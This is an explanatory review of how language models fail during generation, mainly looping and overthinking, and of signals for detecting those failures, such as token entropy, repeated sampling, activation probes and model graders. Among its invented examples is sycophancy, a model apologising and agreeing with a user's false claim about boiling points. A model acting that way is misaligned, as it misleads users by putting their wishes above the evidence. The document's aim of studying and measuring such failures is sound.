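# Inference-time failure modes of language models and their measurable detection signals

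## What is a failure during generation, and which signals can reveal one?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train the network, which sets the billions of numbers inside it, and then run it to answer requests, a stage called inference. An inference-time failure appears at that stage, as when a model repeats itself, keeps reasoning long after it is useful, becomes inconsistent, yields to a user who is wrong, or follows a false line of reasoning while appearing confident. To detect these failures, researchers have proposed signals that a program can compute from the text, the model's probabilities or its internal state, and that should look different when something has gone wrong. How a model produces a sentence determines what these signals could detect.

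### One token at a time

A model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, work through a single step. The model receives a context: the user's request, any standing instructions, and whatever the model has written so far. Layer by layer it turns each token of that context into a long list of numbers, its activations. A mechanism called attention lets the activations at the last position draw on all the earlier ones. From that last list the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

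$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. In the tutorial's toy case a customer-service system has a vocabulary of four moves: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. Raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become, at a temperature of 1, probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token and so looks up the order. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and about one time in five it escalates the case. At a temperature of 0.5 the top option rises to 0.869; at 2 it falls to 0.453. The raw scores never change. (Nobody can divide by zero, so software treats "temperature zero" as an instruction to decode greedily.)

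The chosen token then joins the context, and the whole computation runs again. The token is part of the input for every token after it, and the basic procedure never removes it. Much of what goes wrong later follows from this. If the system happens to draw the first token of an escalation, it will go on to complete it.

Many current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer. Hydari and Iqbal warn that, unless an application adds a search procedure around the model, the trace is a longer run of tokens produced in the ordinary way, not a search through alternatives. It can go wrong in any way that an answer can, and its added length creates more places for errors to occur.

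### Failures of a run, with roots in training

Because the draws differ, a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

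The cause is rounding. A computer rounds as it adds, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the sum, and a server changes that order depending on how many requests it is processing together. When two tokens are nearly tied, those digits can determine which one is chosen. With routines that fix the order, all 1,000 completions were identical, but a test load took 42 seconds instead of 26. Most services don't guarantee identical completions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that test suites and automated grading are commonly built on the assumption that greedy decoding is repeatable.

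So a clean second run is weak evidence that a problem was a fluke, and weaker evidence that somebody has fixed it. The odds of an error come from training, and *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how durable they are. Wang, Yu and colleagues further trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and looked at the positions in its output where probability was most widely spread over the possible next tokens. After 1,360 training steps, the most uncertain fifth of positions still overlapped by more than 86 per cent with the original model's. Earlier training had largely settled where a run could branch, and sampling determined which branch it took. An error that appears in two runs out of a hundred and one that appears in ninety-eight are both inference-time failures on this usage, but only the rare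 one is likely to vanish on a retry.

Five classes of failure matter here, illustrated with invented examples. In looping, a model repeats the same text, as when it lists the rivers of Portugal and writes "the Mondego, the Vouga, the Mondego, the Vouga" until it reaches the length limit. Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. For example, a model multiplying 17 by 6 reaches 102 by the second line of its trace, then fills four more pages with checks and answers 112. In confident wrong reasoning, a model makes an error but presents its answer without any sign of doubt. Asked how many days after 20 February 2024 is 5 March, it overlooks the leap year, counts 28 days in February, and answers 13 instead of 14.

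Detecting a loss of coherence often takes more than one run. For example, a model reads the same lease twice and finds that it permits subletting the first time and forbids it the second. The last class is sycophancy, which means giving a user's view or wishes more weight than the evidence for them warrants. For example, a model correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, the user replies "I'm fairly sure it's higher", and the model apologises and agrees.

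### A list of names is not yet a measurement

Other taxonomies group failures differently. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, groups fifteen modes by whether the problem lies in the model's reasoning, its input, or the surrounding software. The reasoning group includes looping, self-contradiction and overconfidence, but sycophancy is not listed in any group. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) uses the format of a psychiatric manual, explicitly as an analogy, to describe thirty-two dysfunctions on seven axes. These include "Obsessive-Computational Disorder" for repetitive reasoning loops and "Parasitic Hyperempathy" for putting a user's comfort above accuracy. *FailureAtlas* (2026) sorts the failures of serving infrastructure by software layer and by how easily an operator can detect them. It concludes that the most dangerous ones are overwhelmingly silent, meaning that the server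 returns its normal success code along with a corrupted answer.

These catalogues supply vocabulary, but few people have checked whether two people would apply it in the same way. *Psychopathia Machinalis* includes a pilot in which twelve volunteers diagnosed twenty short descriptions of real incidents and on average chose the most popular diagnosis 83.8 per cent of the time. This was easier than labelling a raw transcript, because the volunteers chose from only three options each time and the descriptions gave only the essentials of each incident.

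*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how hard it is to classify failures. Beesetty ran twelve models on mathematics problems in eleven languages and sorted the failures with a model grader, a language model that labels the output of language models. The most common category in every model was "Compositional Collapse", which covered transcripts that mention a required part of the problem and then drop or misapply it. However, 50.1 per cent of the 1,546 failures showed evidence for more than one category, and the classifier assigned the first that matched. Depending on the order of the tests, the share of Compositional Collapse ranged from 26.4 to 76.4 per cent.

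Agreement between raters was no better. Beesetty measured it with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Native speakers and the grader reached 0.932 on whether an answer was correct, but 0.093 on whether a failure was a case of Collapse. The grader's instructions caused most of the disagreement about Collapse. Two sets of native speakers agreed with each other at 0.659, and when Beesetty gave the same grader the wording that the human raters had used, its agreement with the second set rose from 0.147 to 0.636.

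Some of the disagreement came from translation errors. In a problem about spotted puppies, the Bengali and Chinese translations omitted the detail that one owner's 702 puppies had spots. The Bengali transcripts reached 11 per cent, which is correct for the translated text, but the answer key gave 89. On the 32 transcripts from the two problems with this defect, the grader recorded Collapse 27 times, while the two sets of native speakers recorded it four and eight times. The study covers one taxonomy and eight underlying problem types, so the exact figures will not carry over to other work. But researchers judge every detection signal by how well it matches somebody's labels, so the quality of those labels limits how good any signal can be shown to be.

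### Five places to look for a signal

The easiest signals to obtain come from the generated text itself. A program can count repeated phrases, measure the length of a reasoning trace, or look for words that express hesitation. It needs only the output, including the trace if it checks the trace.

Token probabilities say more, if the service exposes them. One can take the probability of the whole answer, the lowest probability of any token in it, or the gap between the top two candidates at each step. The commonest choice is token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

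$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and gives every other token 0. The entropy is the sum of each probability times the absolute value of its natural logarithm, which is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.80 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if one token had all the probability, and 1.10 if the three tokens were equally likely.

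An entropy of 0.80 is high for a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues collected over a million tokens from a smaller Qwen model working on competition mathematics. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth exceeded 0.672. Low values occurred on word endings, code fragments and pieces of formulas, while high values clustered on words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could change direction. Wang and colleagues call these high-entropy tokens forks. When they lowered the temperature only at the forks, the model's scores fell.

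High entropy does not always mark an important decision, though. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" competing with "company's", where the probability is spread out but the choice doesn't matter. The probabilities are also slightly unstable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared them across repeated runs and different hardware, and found negligible variation near 0 and 1 but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8, roughly the range where an uncertainty signal needs to be reliable.

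Repeated sampling needs no access to probabilities. The operator sends the same prompt several times and measures how far the answers agree, by exact match, by checking whether one contradicts another, or by grouping answers that mean the same thing and computing the entropy over the groups (semantic entropy). Ten extra samples add about ten times the computation needed to generate one answer. The method misses mistakes that the model repeats in every sample, because the answers still agree.

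A fourth source is the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property from these numbers. The probe in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) is meant to detect fabricated names, dates and citations in long answers. For each token the model writes, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at a late layer, using learned weights, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. This adds almost no computation. On Llama-3.3-70B, a model with downloadable weights, the probe gave a random fabricated item a higher score than a random genuine one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for a form of semantic entropy.

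That gap is large, but achieving it requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which most customers of a closed service don't have. Here a language model with web search produced the labelled examples. In a test on text with planted errors, it caught about 81 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of the unaltered items.

The last signal comes from a model grader, which needs only the text. A separate model, or the one that wrote the answer, is asked how likely the answer is to be right. In this literature, graders are used both to mark answers against a reference and to monitor live systems, where there is no reference. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) used a grader to mark short answers against a reference, and it agreed with two human annotators on 98.8 and 96.2 per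 cent of 400 responses. Such agreement is poor evidence of how well a grader would judge answers without a reference.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) found that token probabilities and repeated sampling generally beat model graders on question answering, though the ranking among the better signals depended on the dataset and the model. Chauhan and colleagues, who tested four models on nine datasets, also found no single best signal. A simple classifier trained on several signals beat the best individual signal in 30 of 32 settings. Combinations built only from repeated sampling did nearly as well as combinations of all the signals, so an operator without access to a model's internals may lose less than expected. Both studies tested for false answers but not for loops or sycophancy.

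### Counting hits and false alarms

Most signals yield a score, and somebody has to choose a threshold above which the score raises a flag. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 answers, of which 100 are failures:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Suppose a detector checks 100 failures and 900 sound answers, and flags 80 of the failures and 90 of the sound answers. Its detection rate, also called recall, is the share of failures it flags, or 80 per cent. Its false-positive rate is the share of sound answers it flags, or 10 per cent. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct, which is 80 of 170, or about 47 per cent. Lowering the detector's threshold catches more failures but also flags more sound answers.

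Unlike the other two, precision depends on how common failures are. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example of a classifier whose detection rate stays at 60 per cent and false-positive rate at 40 per cent. Its precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33 when the number of positives among twenty cases drops from ten to five.

To compare signals without choosing a threshold, researchers plot each signal's detection rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that the signal scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen sound answer. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC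 is 0.83. A signal that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates failures from sound answers perfectly has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC doesn't account for how rare failures are, so when they are rare, even a signal with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms.

PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against the detection rate. A detector that guesses at random has an average PR-AUC equal to the share of failures in the data, which would be 0.10 for the table above. A PR-AUC is therefore hard to interpret without that share. For example, a PR-AUC of 0.4 is twenty times the chance level when 2 per cent of answers fail, but below chance when half of them fail.

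Calculating any of these numbers requires knowing which answers failed, and a test is designed to provide that information. In *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection*, a draft standard for testing systems that monitor deployed models, Gaikwad (2026) states that an operator can measure the share of faults detected only by introducing faults on purpose, because production records do not show undetected faults (the 20 in the table).

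## Why do models get stuck repeating themselves, and how is a loop detected?

Looping takes less judgement to label than the other failures because the repetition is visible in the text. Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2020, when they showed that language models produce generic, repetitive text at low temperatures. Later researchers linked this to repetition in the training data, and it became less severe as models grew and developers trained them on better examples of following instructions. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that severe looping returned with reasoning models. Developers train these models on traces that contain a lot of restating and backtracking, which take a model back to a point it has already passed.

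### Which models loop

Pipis and colleagues ran nine openly available reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

All nine models looped at low temperature, and they looped less as the temperature rose. At temperature zero, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 per cent of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37 per cent. Distillation, which means training a small "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher", made an even bigger difference. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4 per cent. The same student looped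 more often on harder problems, in 51 per cent of responses to the 20 hardest and 13 per cent of responses to the 20 easiest.

A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute looping to "errors in learning", which are gaps between the training data and the probabilities the model learns. The Phi-4 reasoning models fit this explanation less well because they looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they ran out of tokens.

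*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about size. It introduces 700 problems meant to provoke loops, such as long square roots and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and reports no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. But it counts two kinds of loop, which behave differently. Loops of whole statements occurred in 45 per cent of responses from a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen, 36 per cent from the 32-billion version and 6 per cent from QwQ-32B, which is roughly the pattern on AIME. Loops of digits were common in models of every size, including ones with no reasoning training, so the disagreement about size comes largely from digit loops. Distillation doesn't have to produce loops, though, since one distilled 8-billion-parameter model repeated statements in only 6 per cent of responses.

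### A hard step forward and an easy step back

One AIME problem pairs twelve letters at random into six two-letter words and asks for the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, but then began restating that each word consists of its two letters in alphabetical order, and eventually wrote nothing else. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace just before the final loop and had OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher model each continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They also drew 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for insights needed for the solution. GPT-5 found at least one such insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in 1 of the student's.

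Their Proposition 3.1 explains how training could produce this. Suppose that a certain kind of decision comes up in $n$ equally common versions, each with its own correct next step. In every version the training data takes the correct step with probability $1-p$, and with probability $p$ takes an easy step back, such as repeating a known fact. Suppose also that the model can't tell the versions apart, so that it must use the same probabilities for all of them: $q_0$ for the step back and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for the steps forward. Training favours the values that make the data most likely, which are those that maximise

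$$p \ln q_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1-p}{n} \ln q_i$$

while summing to one. The solution is $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$. The step back keeps all of its probability, and the steps forward have to share theirs.

Suppose $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$. The training data moves forward 70% of the time, but the model can't distinguish the five forward steps, so it gives each a probability of only 0.7/5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding picks the step back, which has probability 0.3. This returns the model to the same decision, and it steps back again. With two indistinguishable forward steps, each would get 0.35, so the model would move forward, though its choice between them would be a guess. With three, each would get about 0.23, which is less than 0.3, so the model would loop.

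Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, although the calculation involves no preference about risk. It assumes that the model can't distinguish the versions at all and ignores having been there before. Real models can read everything they have written, so Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on a small network trained from scratch. Its task was to walk through a graph from a start node to a junction with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. In the training walks, each move went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the junction is hard, because every other node has a single way forward.

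With greedy decoding the network mostly bounced between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48 per cent of cases, although picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20 per cent. When the branches were shorter, the network learned which one to take, and the loops all but disappeared. (These are corrected figures. The authors retrained their small networks after a reader pointed out a fault in how they had padded the training data.)

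### Repeating the same mistake

Loops can also arise when nothing is hard to learn. In a second version of the task, each training walk follows one of the five branches, picked at random, to its end and returns to the start if the branch was wrong. The correct probability for each branch is 0.2, but the trained network might give 0.25 to one and 0.15 to another. If these errors changed from one visit to the next, they would do little harm, because greedy decoding would then take different branches.

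The network's errors persisted across visits to the junction. Its top-ranked choice was the same on consecutive visits 80 per cent of the time, and its second-ranked choice was the same 60 per cent of the time. Greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked choice, so the network can't simply have been copying its earlier moves. Greedy decoding solved 44 per cent of cases, while sampling solved about 99 per cent at every positive temperature tested. Training on walks that slightly favoured unvisited branches eliminated the greedy loops.

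Something similar happened on an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B left the last digit out of a sum and derived a contradiction. It identified the contradiction and started again, but repeated the mistake about five more times.

Repetition makes further repetition more likely, whatever started the loop. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured this in eleven models by placing up to 200 copies of a passage in the context. The probability the models assigned to the passage's next token rose steeply over the first few copies. After 200 copies, the typical probability was 99.75 per cent in the model least prone to repetition and almost exactly 100 per cent in the most prone. Pipis and colleagues reproduced the build-up in their graph task by making one in every thousand training examples an endless loop.

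A higher temperature helps a model leave a loop, but it doesn't correct the probabilities that led there. How much this matters depends on the size of the error. In the task with random branches, the network at a temperature of 1 needed about as many steps as a perfect learner. In a version of the hard task whose training walks sometimes tried wrong branches, it needed 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The AIME results look more like the hard task, because the students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher at temperatures where loops had nearly vanished. An operator who raises the temperature until a loop counter reads zero may still have a model that wastes tokens, and the waste is harder to notice without the loops.

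### Counting exact repeats

The 30-token rule is strict on purpose. Pipis and colleagues also tried a looser one, with the following results at temperature zero:

| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 37% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% |

When they read the responses that only the looser rule had flagged, they found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. A strict rule avoids these false alarms but detects loops late. If a model repeats a 50-token paragraph, a 30-token sequence reaches its twentieth occurrence only after 19 × 50 + 30 = 980 tokens. That is fine for scoring finished responses but slow for stopping one that is still being generated.

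Faster rules look only at the end of the text. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) flags a run that ends with the same sequence of 5 to 40 tokens three times in a row, or that contains four consecutive lines that are identical apart from numbering. Against human labels on 81 outputs, this rule had a precision of 0.878 and a detection rate of 0.818. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts a response as a loop only if it both repeats itself and reaches its length limit, so its rule can't be applied until the run is over. Because these definitions differ so much, loop rates from separate studies are not directly comparable.

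Rules of this kind cannot detect a loop that changes its wording. A user on OpenAI's forum posted an example under the title *What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?*. The user asked a model, which the post calls 5.4-mini, to recommend a tool for drawing dependency graphs. The model named a product called Repotoire on line after line, with remarks such as "still duplicate" and "already used, so move on", and few of the lines match exactly.

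*Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) detects near-repeats by comparing meanings. It splits a trace at its paragraph breaks, uses a small language model to convert each paragraph into a list of numbers, and flags any paragraph whose similarity to an earlier one is at least 0.99. This threshold allows small variations but probably not thorough rewording. On graduate-level science questions at temperature zero, flagged paragraphs made up 57 to 63 per cent of the tokens three distilled models wrote.

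Comparing every paragraph with all the earlier ones is too slow for live use, so Xie and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at each paragraph break. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC across four test sets was 0.96 to 0.99 at temperature zero and 0.80 to 0.97 at temperature 0.6. After two flagged paragraphs in a row, their software cuts the trace and prompts the model to finish within a fixed budget. On the science questions at temperature zero, this shortened the same model's responses by 54 per cent, while accuracy fell from 44.95 to 42.42 per cent. At 0.6, where the model looped less, it shortened responses by 14 per cent and accuracy didn't change. Some runs began looping again after the cut.

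The probe is evidence only that activations inside a loop differ from those outside it. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's title that models repeat themselves "self-knowingly".

### Signals before and after the onset

*Circular Reasoning* looks for signs that appear before the wording repeats. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping and 50 non-looping samples, and found that words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually dense just before a loop and drew an unusually large share of the model's attention. These are the high-entropy forks that Wang and colleagues described. Once the loop began, token entropy dropped towards zero. An entropy monitor therefore has to look for many uncertain tokens before the loop begins and hardly any afterwards.

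The activations gave advance notice as well. When Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by their activations, a trace could start cycling through the same few groups while its wording was still changing. Their detector gives each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$ from its activations and keeps a running total:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in normal text. A single high score raises the total only briefly, but a series of them adds up. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

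Across eight models, the detector predicted between 64 and 76 per cent of statement loops, typically more than 1,300 tokens before they began. It also flagged between 24 and 34 per cent of normal responses. The paper's description of these false alarms as low holds only for a test set in which half the responses loop. For the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the detector predicted 74 per cent of loops and flagged 24 per cent of normal responses. On a set of ordinary exam questions, 6 per cent of that model's responses contained statement loops. If the detector performed equally well there, 1,000 responses would yield about 44 correct alarms and 226 false ones. An early warning this unreliable might justify an extra check that takes little compute, but not ending the response.

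*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) acts after a loop has started and targets the low-entropy state. It monitors the last 256 tokens for three signs: fewer than 20 per cent of the tokens are distinct, the text compresses to less than 12 per cent of its original size, or the most likely token has had a probability above 0.9 for at least six consecutive steps. If two of the three hold and the repetition persists, it deletes the repetitive stretch from the stored context that the model attends to.

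The intervention reduced the share of looping runs from 100 to 1.3 per cent for a small Qwen model on prompts designed to cause loops. This result is partly circular, because the study defines a loop using the same two cut-offs for distinct tokens and compression, plus a length near the limit. If the intervention only turned an exact loop into a reworded one, the run would count as a success. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their signals may miss repetition that uses different words.

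Their tests also show that confidence alone isn't enough. With only the probability signal, 35.4 per cent of runs still looped, and 21.2 per cent of interventions came too early, compared with 1.7 per cent for the full system. Models are confident about most tokens even when they aren't looping, especially in formatting. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies a related problem with monitors that compare each token's log-probability with the value expected under the model's own distribution. In a confident loop, the model gives the repeated token a high probability and then produces it, so the two values are close and the monitor doesn't detect the loop.

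### Sampling settings that close the exit

Most systems sample from only a subset of tokens. In top-p sampling, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, often 0.9, and discards the rest. If one token's probability reaches the threshold by itself, it is the only one left. When this stays true of every token in a repeated passage, the loop can't end before the length limit, a condition Chen and Wang call a lock.

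Eleven models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters were each tested on 150 repeated passages. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, between 71 and 100 per cent of the passages were still locked during the last ten copies, but none were locked when sampling from the full distribution. A low temperature makes locking easier. If a temperature of 0.7 is applied before the top-p cut, a token needs an original probability of only about 0.823 to reach the 0.9 threshold.

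However, most loops persist without the cut. When Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote structured text such as tables and lists at a temperature of 0.6 with no cut, 53 and 40 of 360 runs looped until the 3,000-token limit, compared with 59 and 54 under the developers' recommended settings. Removing the cut makes it possible to escape a loop, but the chance is too small to make much difference within 3,000 tokens.

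The usual remedy is a penalty that lowers the raw scores of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount. With a penalty of 1, a token needs a probability of 0.961 instead of 0.9 to lock, and tokens in an established loop easily exceed that. A frequency penalty grows with every occurrence, and when it covered the whole context, no passage stayed locked. But both penalties also lower the scores of tokens that a good answer has to reuse. Xie and colleagues found that a frequency penalty cut one model's score on a set of maths problems from 90.8 to 43.8 per cent. When Lazaridis and colleagues applied a strong repetition penalty to a model writing Rust code, the model replaced the standard command `writeln!` with an invented one, `writable!`. The model also produced the refusal "I cannot help with thus".

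A more selective penalty, DRY (short for "Don't Repeat Yourself"), acts on a token only if it would extend a sequence that already appears in the context. With the default settings, it subtracts $0.8 \times 1.75^{\,m-2}$ from the token's raw score, where $m$ is the length of the matching sequence. A match of three tokens lowers the score by 1.4, and a match of ten lowers it by about 70. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) reports that DRY reduced the share of steps that continued an earlier sequence of four or more tokens by 47 per cent, from 0.124 to 0.065. Random penalties applied with the same frequency had no detectable effect. Popular programs for running open models, including llama.cpp, offer DRY.

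To protect formatting, DRY stops measuring a match at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. Chen and Wang show that this can leave the penalty too weak to stop some loops. Suppose a model keeps repeating a data record whose longest run of tokens without these characters is six. The match can never be longer than five tokens, so the penalty never exceeds 0.8 × 1.75³, or about 4.3, however many times the record recurs. If the longest run is eight tokens, the limit is about 13.1, which is usually enough to stop the loop.

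In an experiment that inserted colons at regular intervals, 61 per cent of locked passages with six-token runs stayed locked under DRY, compared with only 0.2 per cent of those with eight-token runs. When models wrote freely, all 199 loops that occurred despite DRY had runs of seven tokens or fewer. This weakness matters because loops are most common in structured text. Under default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21 per cent of structured outputs and in none of its prose.

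Chen and Wang propose an extra penalty that grows with the number of times a continuation has already occurred. Adding it to DRY reduced looping runs from 167 to 34 out of 1,800, and runs that looped to the limit from 150 to none. It doesn't help when a user wants repetition. On requests to copy a text several times, success fell from above 90 per cent to about 10 per cent with DRY, with or without the new penalty.

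The two studies differ on whether DRY harms reasoning. Weidmann and colleagues found no measurable loss on Llama-3-70B. Chen and Wang measured losses of 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on mathematics problems, which they attribute to derivations constantly reusing short expressions. When they replaced DRY's penalty with their own, accuracy returned to the default level and only one of the 1,800 runs looped to the limit. For mathematics on a small model, their penalty looks like the better choice.

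### Loops in released models

Google's Gemma 4 models, released in 2026, loop on long factual lists. Lazaridis and colleagues asked the smallest model, with reasoning off, to name the 88 constellations, and it looped in seven of eight attempts. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly right and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". When asked to list the episodes of *The Wire*, the largest model looped in five of eight attempts with reasoning on and in none with it off.

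Commercial models have looped less in tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, looped about 5 per cent of the time with reasoning on when given problems that Duan and colleagues designed to provoke loops. ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1.6 looped 16 per cent of the time on the same problems. Nearly all of these loops repeated digits, and none of the three models looped on the ordinary exam questions.

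*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes three types of repetition in a live system. A presence penalty fixed only one of them. Two other remedies worked on all three: beam search (which compares several continuations at once) with early stopping, and further training on pairs of good and repetitive outputs. Liquid AI, which develops small models, trained an early version of one of its models to avoid loops, reducing the loop rate on reasoning-heavy prompts from 10.2 to 1.4 per cent. The model's test scores also rose, which the company attributes to the model reaching answers that loops had previously cut off.

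Lazaridis and colleagues switched off or altered a few internal components in each Gemma 4 model. The number of loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 runs on prompts and random seeds that they had not used to choose the edits. With a higher length limit, the two larger models still failed in another way, using thousands of tokens to check and rephrase a fact they couldn't recall. Rules that look for identical text are poorly suited to catching this.

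## When does further reasoning stop helping, and can a monitor tell?

A reasoning model can waste thousands of tokens without repeating a line, and researchers use the word "overthinking" for several different problems. A model may settle on an answer and keep rechecking it without changing it. It may find the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one. Or it may switch from one approach to another without settling on any answer. Stopping early saves tokens in the first case and can preserve the right answer in the second. In the third, the model has no settled answer, so stopping early only makes it guess sooner.

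### Forcing an answer partway through

To find where a reasoning trace stopped being useful, researchers cut it off after each step, add the marker that normally ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Final answer:", and let the model complete the answer. This shows how the answer changes along the trace.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines the redundancy of a correct trace as $1 - k^*/N$, where $N$ is the number of steps and $k^*$ is the earliest step after which the model gives the right answer if forced to answer there. A 40-step trace with the right answer available after step 4 has a redundancy of 90 per cent. Across 1,880 correct traces from four models on school and competition mathematics, average redundancy ranged from 61 to 93 per cent across combinations of model and test. In six of the eight combinations, the median $k^*$ was the first step.

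If a model needs only the first step of its reasoning to reach an answer, it may not need written reasoning at all, and the redundancy figure then mostly reflects how easy the problem was. Redundancy also depends on which model has to answer from the partial trace. When GPT-4o mini replaced the original model, the redundancy of Qwen3-30B's traces on competition problems fell from 91 to 31 per cent, while that of DeepSeek-R1's fell from 69 to 58 per cent. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) counts reasoning tokens as surplus once a model has first reached the answer it will eventually give, right or wrong. By that measure, 41 to 52 per cent of the reasoning tokens of five models were surplus.

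Zhai and colleagues attribute surplus reasoning to training that rewards correct answers regardless of length. They prove that no finite average length is optimal under such a reward. This holds only if longer reasoning can always slightly raise the chance of a correct answer, but several experiments suggest that it sometimes lowers that chance.

### Losing a right answer

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) forced an answer at every step of each reasoning trace to count the traces that reached the right answer but ended on a wrong one. A Qwen3 model did this on 22 per cent of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and on 33 per cent of AIME 2025 problems. Cutting every trace at its first right answer would have raised accuracy from 55.8 to 77.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond and from 58.3 to 91.7 per cent on AIME.

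No monitor could achieve this, because finding the first right answer requires the answer key. Counting the first right answer also gives the model many attempts. A program guessing at random among four options at ten independent points would pick the right one at least once 94 per cent of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that chance can't be the main explanation for lost right answers, because in their tests with images, models lost them more often on free-form questions (24 per cent) than on multiple-choice ones (11 per cent). Some of the losses are certainly reasoning errors. In one trace, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although its own explanation had the herring increasing.

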